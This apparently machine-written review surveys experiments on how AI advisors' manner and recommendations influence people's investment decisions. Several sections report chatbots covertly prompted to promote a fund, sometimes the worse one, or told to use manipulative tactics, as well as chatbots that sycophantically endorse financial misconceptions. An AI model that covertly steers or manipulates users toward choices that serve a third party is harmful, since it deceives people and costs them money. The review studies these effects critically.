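According to the paper's title, pairing "improves" collaboration, but the three largest effects in the paper are all harmful. A direct test would be to use these results to choose an agent for each new participant, then compare those participants with others who got an agent at random. Ju and Aral disclose that they co-founded a company that sells AI personalisation, which gives them a commercial interest in the answer.

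### A robo-advisor called Charles

Experiments on human-like financial advisors began before large language models were common. Those advisors had simpler conversations than today's, but some of the experiments measured investment outcomes, which few newer experiments do.

Back, Morana and Spann (2021), in *Do Robo-Advisors Make Us Better Investors?*, studied the disposition effect, which is investors' tendency to sell assets that have risen and hold on to those that have fallen. They measured it by subtracting one proportion from another:

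disposition effect = share of gains sold − share of losses sold

Someone who sells 20% of their winning assets and 14% of their losing ones has a disposition effect of 0.06. A value of zero means they sell both at the same rate.

Participants traded six imaginary assets over ten rounds. In each round, an asset's price rose by 6% or fell by 5%. The best asset had a 60% chance of rising and the worst had a 40% chance, but participants didn't know which was which. After *r* rises and *f* falls, the odds that an asset is the best one and not the worst are

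(0.6/0.4)<sup>*r* − *f*</sup>

With four rises and one fall, the odds are about 3.4 to 1. The asset with the highest price has risen most often, so the sensible strategy is to buy it and sell the others. Good advice was therefore easy to define, unlike in most real markets.

The advisor, a chatbot named Charles, had a picture of a person, made small talk and gave this advice when users asked for it. In the first experiment, 97 people traded with Charles and 98 traded alone. Those with Charles sold a larger share of their losing assets (23% against 14%), so their disposition effect was lower (−0.07 against 0.06). They also finished with more points (2,136 against 2,062, p = 0.036).

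That result shows that good advice helps, but not whether Charles's human manner also helps. In the second experiment, Back and colleagues gave 259 people the same advice, either from Charles or from a plain button marked "Recommendation".

| | Charles | Button |
|---|---|---|
| How social the advisor seemed (1 to 7) | 5.25 | 4.94 |
| Average requests for advice | 3.19 | 4.71 |
| Users who never asked for advice | 32% | 12% |
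| Weight users gave the advice (0 to 1) | 0.53 | 0.48 |
| Disposition effect | −0.02 | −0.03 |
| Final points | 2,109 | 2,119 |

Charles seemed more social, and users rated his concern for their interests higher (4.60 against 4.18, p = 0.025), but they did not make better decisions. Almost a third of them never asked Charles for advice. Those who did may have given his advice a little more weight, but the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.26).

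Back and colleagues think people ask a human-like advisor for help less often because asking threatens their sense of being in charge. Another reason may be that Charles's users had to type a request, while the others only had to click. Back and colleagues reject this explanation because Charles's users sent slightly more requests in total when questions about other things are counted. Their argument isn't quite convincing, because a button marked "Recommendation" constantly reminds users that advice is available, while a chat window can be used for all kinds of conversation.

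Charles's users also felt less responsible for their results (4.51 versus 4.79 on a seven-point scale, p = 0.039). Back and colleagues see this as a benefit because people may sell a losing asset more readily if they can blame someone else for buying it. If the advice were worse, though, feeling less responsible could make people less careful.

Earnings showed no clear difference, but the estimate is imprecise. A rough 95% confidence interval, calculated from the published averages, runs from 78 points lower with Charles to 58 points higher. Access to advice raised earnings by about 74 points in the first experiment, so a human manner could have cancelled most of that benefit or added substantially to it.

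### When a chatty advisor recommends the wrong portfolio

Charles always gave good advice. *Conversational robo advisors as surrogates of trust* (Hildebrand and Bergner, 2020) also tested the effects of bad advice. The study compared a robo-advisor that asked its questions in a chat with one that asked the same questions in an ordinary online form. All participants were active private investors.

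The first of their four studies is the most relevant to personality because it compared the form, a plain chat, and a chat with emojis and small acknowledgements such as "Great, thanks!" The 307 participants rated their emotional trust in the advisor from 1 to 7, and the average was 3.27 for the form, 3.90 for the plain chat and 4.37 for the friendly chat. The emojis and acknowledgements therefore raised emotional trust by about half a point over the plain chat.

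This measure favours the friendly chat, though. One of its three statements was "This financial advisory system displayed a warm and caring attitude toward me." A person could agree partly because they noticed the emojis, without feeling comfortable relying on the advisor. *Trust in Human–AI Collaboration in Finance*, a review of 114 publications from 2018 to 2025, found that researchers in this field define trust inconsistently, so it is risky to compare the half-point here with the trust ratings in other experiments.

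In the second study, 309 people decided how much of 100,000 imaginary coins to invest in the portfolio the advisor had recommended. Users of the friendly chat invested 62.7% on average, and users of the form invested 55.7% (p < 0.05). Among chat users, 19.4% invested everything, compared with 7.8% of form users.

The study shows that a friendly chat can change behaviour, but not that it makes decisions worse. Hildebrand and Bergner paid one randomly chosen participant 1% of any profit. Participants earned nothing on coins they didn't invest and didn't have to pay for losses. Investing everything was therefore the best way to win money, and the chat's users came closer to doing so.

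The third study does show worse decisions. Hildebrand and Bergner gave each of 154 investors the opposite of the portfolio that suited their answers. Cautious investors got a growth portfolio that was mostly stocks, and risk-takers got one designed to preserve capital.

| | Friendly chat | Form |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious investors who accepted | 71.2% | 38.0% |
| Risk-taking investors who accepted | 80.0% | 44.0% |
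| All who accepted | 73.4% | 40.0% |

The overall gap is 33 percentage points (95% confidence interval about 19 to 48), which is by far the largest effect on a financial decision in any of these experiments and very unlikely to be due to chance. In the fourth study, greater trust also led people to accept portfolios with higher annual fees.

Some investors who accepted the "opposite" portfolio were making only a moderate mistake. Hildebrand and Bergner divided investors at the midpoint of the risk scale, so somebody just below it got the growth portfolio even though a balanced one might have suited them. This applied equally to both groups, so it doesn't explain the gap between them.

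A more important limit is that the third study didn't test a chat without the friendly manner. The friendly chat differed from the form in both format and manner, so either could have caused the gap. For instance, people using a form can easily look back over their answers and notice that the recommendation doesn't fit them, while in a chat those answers scroll out of sight. Outgoing and reserved LLM advisors both chat, so the gap between them is probably much smaller than 33 points.

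### Giving the advisor a name

Giving the advisor a human name is a smaller change than having it chat. *Simple anthropomorphism can make an AI advisor as trusted as a romantic partner* (Dolan, 2026) reports on four experiments by Erik Hermann and Max Alberhasky. Participants, who were all in relationships, imagined inheriting $10,000 and chose between a safer fund and a riskier one. They then received a recommendation to switch funds and rated how likely they were to follow it.

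People were more willing to follow the recommendation when it came from their partner than when it came from an AI. In the second experiment, with 298 people, a third group got the recommendation from an AI called Alex. They were about as willing to follow it as the people who got it from their partner, and more willing than those whose AI had no name. The difference was mainly due to emotional trust.

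A name probably doesn't influence people as much as a relationship does. With about 100 people per group, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate difference between Alex and the partner. Participants were also only imagining their partner's advice, and may have found it hard to imagine their partner recommending an investment fund. The comparison between the named and unnamed AI is more useful because it suggests that even a human touch as minor as a name can increase people's stated willingness to follow advice.

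Charles also had a name, as well as a face and small talk, but people who used Charles did no better or worse than those who clicked a button. The results may differ because Hermann and Alberhasky's participants received a recommendation whether they wanted one or not, while Charles's users had to ask, and many didn't. A human manner might make people more willing to follow advice they are given but less willing to ask for it. Most LLM advisors, like Charles, give advice only when asked, although people who open a chat with one have already decided to ask it something.

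In a larger experiment, *Anthropomorphism on Risk Perception* (Reani, He and Bao, 2026) tested a financial decision-support system with different human-like designs on 1,256 people. A more human design indirectly made risks seem smaller by raising both emotional trust and trust in the system's competence. This pattern varied with financial knowledge. Among people with little of it, those who saw the system as more human tended to trust its competence more and, through that trust, to see less risk. This suggests that the people who most need accurate advice might also be the most affected. But this result concerns how risky a decision felt, which may not carry over into choices any better than trust does.

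### Accepting a recommendation or forming a judgment

The experiments with the largest and smallest effects on financial choices gave users different tasks. Hildebrand and Bergner's participants had to accept or reject a finished portfolio. Someone who finds the advisor pleasant and can't judge the portfolio may accept it, so extra trust can lead directly to a worse decision.

In the 2025 advisor experiment, the advisor did not recommend a particular stock, and participants ranked all four themselves. Liking the extroverted advisor therefore could not by itself lead to a bad ranking. The advisor's manner could affect the rankings only by changing what participants learned, such as whether they heard about a company's drawbacks. This may partly explain why the difference in rankings was small and uncertain even though participants were clearly more eager to use the extroverted advisor.

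If this is right, personality will matter more in products that end with a single recommendation and a button to accept it than in those that help users compare several options. No one has tested this with Big Five traits. An experimenter could repeat Hildebrand and Bergner's third study with an outgoing and a reserved version of the same LLM advisor, both recommending the same unsuitable portfolio. If 40% of people accepted it from the reserved version, the experiment would need about 130 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting an increase to 57%, about half of the gap between the chat and the form. Detecting an increase to 47% would take nearly 800 per group, more than any of these experiments had.

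## How far AI advice moves investment choices

What an AI advisor recommends probably influences a user's choice much more than its manner does. In 2026, four groups of researchers measured the effect of recommendations without varying the advisor's personality. Their results help show how much personality could matter. A manner that makes people slightly more willing to follow advice could change choices a good deal if recommendations sway most users, but would have little effect if they sway hardly anyone.

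### A choice with a right answer

Greubel and colleagues offered two funds that follow the same index and differ only in their fees, so the one with higher fees is always worse, whatever the market does.

In a hypothetical example, fund A charges 1 per purchase and 3% of the final value, while fund B charges 4 per purchase and 1% of the final value.

| Paid in each period | Left in fund A after fees | Left in fund B after fees |
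|---|---|---|
| 100 | (100 − 1) × 0.97 = 96.03 | (100 − 4) × 0.99 = 95.04 |
| 200 | (200 − 1) × 0.97 = 193.03 | (200 − 4) × 0.99 = 194.04 |

Market returns multiply both funds by the same number, so they can't change which one is ahead. Fund A is better for anyone who pays in less than 149.50 per period, and fund B for anyone who pays in more. Each fund looks cheaper in one respect, and few people would do the sum in their heads.

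In the experiment, investors received 100 units of play money in each of six periods and decided how much of it to put into a fund. They saw the exact fees only after deciding. One fund charged 2 units plus 9% of the amount invested, and the other charged 6 units plus 3%. The first was cheaper for people who invested up to 66 units per period, and the second was cheaper for everyone else.

Greubel and colleagues had some investors choose a fund alone and required others to first send at least one message to a chatbot running on GPT-5 mini. In its prompt, they gave the chatbot the fees and the amount invested and instructed it to promote one randomly chosen fund, but they supplied no arguments or persuasion tactics. The model could work out which fund was better, since it answered correctly 99% of the time when they simply asked.

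### Good and bad advice both worked

The table shows the percentage of investors who chose the better fund. Without advice, 63.7% did.

| Advisor | Promoted the better fund | Promoted the worse fund | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot, presented neutrally | 87.2% | 34.4% | 52.8 |
| Chatbot, presented as the bank's | 90.0% | 35.2% | 54.8 |
| Another participant | 80.1% | 48.8% | 31.3 |
| Financial professional | 82.2% | 38.4% | 43.8 |

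The neutral chatbot raised the share of correct choices by 23.6 percentage points when it promoted the better fund and lowered it by 29.3 points when it promoted the worse one. At least half of its users would therefore have chosen differently if it had promoted the other fund. The average of the two results is 61%, close to the 64% who chose correctly on their own, so measuring only average decision quality would have made the chatbot appear to make almost no difference.

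Following bad advice cost these investors very little. Under the experiment's payment formula, putting everything into the wrong fund lost an investor about 6 pence on average, and nobody stood to lose more than about 9 pence on average. People might check the sums more carefully if their own pension were at stake. But differences in real-world fees also look trivial in any one year, although they add up over decades.

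The chatbot seemed to mislead even capable investors. Among those who invested 67 units or more, 87.7% chose correctly without advice, but only about 48% did when either version of the chatbot promoted the worse fund. In the University of Bayreuth's *How AI Influences Financial Decisions* (2026), Greubel warns that biased advice can mislead people who would have decided very well alone.

The larger investors who chose the right fund without advice probably understood the fees less well than their choices suggest. Among people who invested less than 67 units, only 28.1% chose correctly without advice. The other 72% picked the fund that was right for larger investors, which had the lower percentage fee. Many people in both groups may have simply chosen the lower percentage fee, which happened to be correct only for the larger investors. The chatbot may therefore often have talked people out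 of a rule of thumb that happened to work, rather than a sound calculation.

Investors noticed some difference in the quality of the advice. They rated their satisfaction with the neutral chatbot's advice at 4.08 out of 5 when it promoted the better fund and 3.75 when it promoted the worse one, a difference significant at the 1% level. Takayanagi and colleagues had concluded from a much smaller experiment that users appear insensitive to the quality of advice. Greubel and colleagues found that users were slightly sensitive to it, but about two-thirds of those who received bad advice still chose the worse fund.

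### Disclosure gave little protection

The bank's version of the chatbot tested whether people resist advice when they know someone profits from it. Another participant played the bank and received £2.50 if the investor chose the promoted fund. Investors knew the bank's bonus depended on their choice, but not how large it was or which fund would earn it.

This warning made no clear difference. When the chatbot promoted the worse fund, 35.2% of investors chose the better one, compared with 34.4% for the neutral chatbot. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about −7 to 9 points, so the warning might still have prevented up to a third of the harm.

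*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) found that specific labels didn't help much either, although a specific warning, such as "your bank earns £2.50 if you pick this fund", would be easier to act on than a general one. The researchers randomly designated a fifth of a set of e-books as sponsored, then had 2,012 people choose one using a chatbot or an ordinary search engine. People chose a sponsored book 61.2% of the time with a chatbot that promoted them and 22.4% with the search engine. Marking these books "Sponsored" did not significantly reduce the chatbot's influence. Choosing the wrong novel does little harm, so these readers had less reason than investors to be suspicious.

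Greubel and colleagues propose checking the recommendations themselves. A firm could not recommend a dominated product, meaning one that is worse than an alternative in every outcome, unless it documented what about the client made the product suitable. This would protect people who ignore warnings, but it would only catch dominated products. It would not stop an advisor from recommending a cheap, well-run stock fund for a student's tuition money.

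### Human advisers moved choices less

The human advisers were less persuasive than the chatbot, even though they earned £2.50 if the investor chose the fund they were promoting. When promoting the better fund, the amateurs got 9.9 points fewer investors to choose correctly than the bank's chatbot did. When they promoted the worse fund, 13.6 points more investors chose correctly than with the chatbot. The professionals were more persuasive than the amateurs, but there were only 200 of them. Their results did not differ significantly from the chatbot's when they promoted the worse fund.

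Greubel and colleagues searched the transcripts for an explanation of the gap. Investors sent about as many messages to human advisers as to the chatbot, and differences in the types of argument did not explain the gap. Positive language did not explain it either, because the human advisers used more of it on average than the chatbot.

Across all the conversations, a 10-point increase in the adviser's positive language, on a 100-point scale, was associated with a rise of about 2 percentage points in the chance that the investor chose the promoted fund. This weakly suggests that an outgoing manner helps to sell a recommendation, but the advisers may also have become more cheerful when the investor was already agreeing with them.

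The best predictor was GPT-5 mini's rating of how persuasive the advice in each transcript was. The chatbot averaged 6.2 out of 9 and the human advisers 4.7, and adjusting for these scores reduced the chatbot's lead from 12.2 points to 2.2. This explanation is nearly circular, since it attributes the chatbot's greater success at persuading people to more persuasive advice, and it does not identify what a designer would have to change.

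### How much of a recommendation people adopt

A choice between two funds shows whether people follow advice, but most investors have to divide their money among several products and can follow a recommendation partway. Psychologists measure this with the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final choice − first choice) / (recommendation − first choice)

If a saver plans to put 40% into stocks, the advisor recommends 60% and the saver settles on 50%, the saver has moved 10 of the 20 percentage points toward the advice, which gives a weight of 0.5. A weight of 0 means ignoring the advice and 1 means adopting it completely. *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* points out that an average can be misleading. A mean of 0.5 could come from a group in which everyone goes halfway, or from one in which half adopt the advice and half ignore it.

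In *Do People Follow AI Advice?*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) measured how far AI advice moved the investment choices of 400 employees in South Korea who manage their own workplace pensions. Each participant divided an imaginary pension among eleven funds, saw a portfolio recommended by an AI, and could then revise their choice. The portfolio came from either GPT-4 Turbo or GPT-4o, chosen at random, and participants did not know which. Given the same information about the funds, GPT-4 Turbo had put 60% of the money into high-risk funds and GPT-4o had put in 20%.

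With eleven funds, the weight of advice has to combine all the changes. For each fund, multiply the change the saver made by the change the advisor recommended, add up the results, and divide by the sum of the squared recommended changes. Suppose a saver starts with 50% in each of two funds, and the advisor says to move 30 points from the first into a third. The saver instead takes 10 points from each and puts 20 into the third. The weight is

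(−10 × −30 + −10 × 0 + 20 × 30) / (30² + 0² + 30²) = 900/1,800 = 0.5

The saver went halfway, and also made a change that nobody had recommended.

Of the 400 participants, 81% revised their portfolios, and 95% of those moved toward the recommendation. Among those who revised, the average weight of advice, meaning the fraction of the distance they moved toward the recommendation, was 0.51. It was 0.41 when people who changed nothing count as zero. These figures are typical of human advice. Bailey, Leon and colleagues (2022), in *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making*, combined 129 datasets and found that people moved their estimates an average of 37% of the way toward the advice when the description of the advisor suggested neither good nor bad advice, and 48% when it suggested good advice.

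The weight of advice can overstate an advisor's influence, because some people would have changed their minds anyway on a second look. Choi and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing people randomly assigned to see a bold recommendation with people assigned to see a cautious one. The difference between the two groups' final portfolios was 37% of the difference between the recommendations (95% confidence interval 30% to 43%). For example, the group that saw the bold recommendation ended up with a share in high-risk funds 13.7 percentage points higher than the other group's, while the recommended shares differed by 40 points.

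After the task, 27% of people believed that their original portfolio had offered both a higher return and a lower risk than the recommendation, but this was true of only 3%. Those who were wrong moved 14% of the way to the recommendation, compared with 26% for everyone else. Their mistaken belief may have led them to resist the advice, or they may have formed it afterwards to justify ignoring the advice.

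### Explanations and risk

Half of the participants also saw a short paragraph explaining the recommended portfolio. A rationale might protect users by giving them something to check, or it might make weak advice look better. Choi and colleagues did not detect an effect. Participants who saw the rationale adopted 41% of the difference between the recommendations, compared with 32% for those who did not (p = 0.179). The likely range for the rationale's effect runs from slightly less influence to about 22 percentage points more, so it is unlikely to have made these participants much more resistant to the advice. However, the rationale was one fixed paragraph that users could not question.

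To find out whether the advice improved the portfolios, Choi and colleagues calculated the Sharpe ratio, which measures how much extra return an investment offers for its risk:

Sharpe ratio = (expected return − return on a safe investment) / standard deviation of returns

If a safe account pays 2%, a portfolio with an expected return of 6% and a standard deviation of 10% has a Sharpe ratio of 0.4, and so does one with an expected return of 10% and a standard deviation of 20%. The second portfolio is twice as risky, but its expected return above the safe rate is also twice as large.

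Compared with the cautious recommendation, the bold one raised the expected return of people's final portfolios by 1.2 percentage points a year and their standard deviation by 2.1 points. People took more risk, but the recommendation had no detectable effect on their Sharpe ratios, which measure excess return per unit of risk.

That conclusion depends on how the funds' returns are assumed to move together. Choi and colleagues treated the returns as uncorrelated, which gave the cautious recommendation the higher Sharpe ratio. When they assumed a modest correlation of 0.2 between every pair of funds, the bold recommendation had the higher ratio. The Sharpe ratio is therefore an unreliable measure of quality here, but the change in risk is clear under both assumptions.

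### A chatbot instructed to manipulate

In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind tested whether Gemini 3 Pro sways people more when prompted to manipulate them. The experiments covered public policy, health and finance. In the finance part, 3,309 participants in Britain, the United States and India divided an imaginary sum between a stable fund and a risky one.

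One group then talked to a chatbot that had a hidden goal of promoting one of the funds and was told not to deceive anyone. Another group's chatbot had the same kind of goal but was told to use manipulative tactics. The comparison group read cards that also favoured one fund, so the experiment measured what a chatbot adds to one-sided written arguments.

| Outcome | Cards | Chatbot with a goal | Chatbot told to manipulate | Odds ratio, goal only | Odds ratio, manipulation |
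|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Put much more into the promoted fund, having not opposed it at first | 17% | 42% | 49% | 3.5 | 4.8 |
| Switched most of the money to the promoted fund | 35% | 62% | 65% | 3.1 | 3.4 |
| Asked to discuss the plan with a professional | 17% | 19% | 20% | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Staked a bonus on the plan | 52% | 60% | 62% | 1.4 | 1.5 |

Each odds ratio compares a chatbot with the cards. The odds of an outcome are the number of people who had it divided by the number who didn't. For switching, the odds ratio was 3.1, but people were about 1.8 times as likely to switch with the chatbot (62%) as with the cards (35%).

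Both chatbots had a large effect on how people divided the imaginary money and a smaller effect on what they did with their bonus, worth about a pound. Neither had a clear effect on requests for professional advice. The bonus choice is the better guide to behaviour. Staking the bonus was not a mistake, because it could double or halve, making the possible gain twice the possible loss. The experiment had no correct answer, so it measured the chatbots' influence on decisions but not the quality of those decisions.

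The two chatbots were meant to differ in how they persuaded, so comparing them is the closest these experiments come to testing manner. Telling the chatbot to manipulate added a statistically significant 7 points to the first outcome. It also added 2 or 3 points to switching and to staking the bonus, but those differences could be chance. By comparison, replacing the cards with the ordinary chatbot added 25 and 27 points to the first two outcomes. But Akbulut and colleagues counted manipulative tactics only in the conversations about public policy, so it is unclear how much the two finance chatbots' replies differed.

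Although each chatbot was instructed in its prompt to promote one fund, participants didn't find the chatbots especially biased. They rated the chatbots about 3.5 out of 5 for offering a balanced and objective perspective, and about 3.8 for making the user's best decision the main priority.

### Correcting mistaken beliefs

The same persuasive power can help people who hold false beliefs about money. Ross, So and Lo (2026), in *Breaking Bad Financial Habits*, asked American workers how strongly they agreed with ten common misconceptions, such as the idea that commission-free trading costs nothing. Each person then talked with GPT-4o about the misconception they believed most strongly. The model's prompt included counterarguments based on finance professors' reasoning.

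In the first study, each person discussed a misconception and a harmless opinion (for example, that cats are better pets than dogs) with a chatbot. Agreement with the misconception fell by about 30 points more than agreement with the opinion, on a scale from −100 to 100. People ended up roughly neutral on the misconception instead of convinced of the opposite. The change was still there ten days later, although only 41% of those invited back took part.

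The second study compared several ways of thinking about the misconception. A chatbot told to change the person's mind lowered agreement with the misconception by 49 points compared with an unrelated task. A chatbot told to discuss the belief neutrally had no detectable effect on average, and neither did having people write down their own reasons.

Neutral discussion even strengthened some people's misconceptions. After it, 27.6% of participants had moved at least 5 points further toward the misconception, compared with 10.8% after the unrelated task. Ross and colleagues suggest that a belief seems more reasonable when a chatbot discusses it without objecting. When the researchers asked GPT-4o for its own view, it also agreed on average with several of the misconceptions, so it may have endorsed some of them in conversation.

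An advisor prompted to be warm and to avoid contradicting people could have much the same effect as the neutral chatbot, and its users might leave more confident that a company can't cut its dividend. Zaino reports that So cites sycophancy as one reason off-the-shelf chatbots correct so little. But the neutral chatbot's prompt told it not to change anyone's mind, so an off-the-shelf chatbot without that instruction might correct more.

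The 49-point figure is probably somewhat too high. Ross and colleagues excluded people who sent fewer than three relevant messages, but only from the group with the persuasive chatbot. That group lost 24% of its members, while the other groups lost 5% or less. If none of the excluded people had changed their minds, the average would be about 37 points, which is still large. They also write that only the persuasive chatbot held a multi-turn conversation, so some of its advantage over the neutral one may come from the longer conversation.

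In a third study, people's beliefs changed about half as much when the chatbot's arguments were too simple for their knowledge of finance, and they rated that chatbot as less competent. Arguments more advanced than they needed did no harm. An outgoing advisor that keeps its arguments simple could therefore lose influence with experienced investors, whether its advice is good or bad. However, all three studies measured beliefs rather than investment choices, and people who stop believing that trading is free may still trade just as often.

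### Measuring decision quality in a personality experiment

These experiments and the 2025 advisor experiment used four different benchmarks, and each can miss a kind of harm that another would detect.

| Benchmark | What it detects | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| An expert's ranking | Choices that don't suit the investor | Small effects, when there are few stocks to rank |
| A dominated option | Mistakes that are mistakes for everyone | Investments that are good value but wrong for this person |
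| Movement toward the advice | How much influence the advisor has | Whether the advice was any good |
| The Sharpe ratio | Poor return for the risk taken | Too much or too little risk for this person |

For a first test of personality, the dominated option is the best choice. It needs no assumptions about future returns, and researchers can use it to measure reliance and decision quality together. They would build an outgoing and a reserved version of the same LLM advisor and have each promote the better fund to half of its users and the worse fund to the rest. With invented numbers, the shares choosing the better fund might be:

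| Advisor | Promotes the better fund | Promotes the worse fund | Average | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reserved | 85% | 37% | 61% | 48 |
| Outgoing | 89% | 31% | 60% | 58 |

The averages are almost the same, but users rely more on the outgoing advisor. A study would need about 2,100 people to detect this ten-point difference between the gaps.

That design can't show whether an outgoing advisor gives worse advice when left to itself, because the researchers decide what it recommends. To test that, they would let both versions choose which fund to recommend and count the errors. They could also test suitability by offering four funds: low-fee and high-fee versions of a stock fund and a cash fund. The student with tuition to pay should choose the low-fee cash fund. Choosing the high-fee cash fund would be a mistake about fees and choosing the low-fee stock fund a mistake about risk, so the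 researchers could see which mistake each personality made more common.
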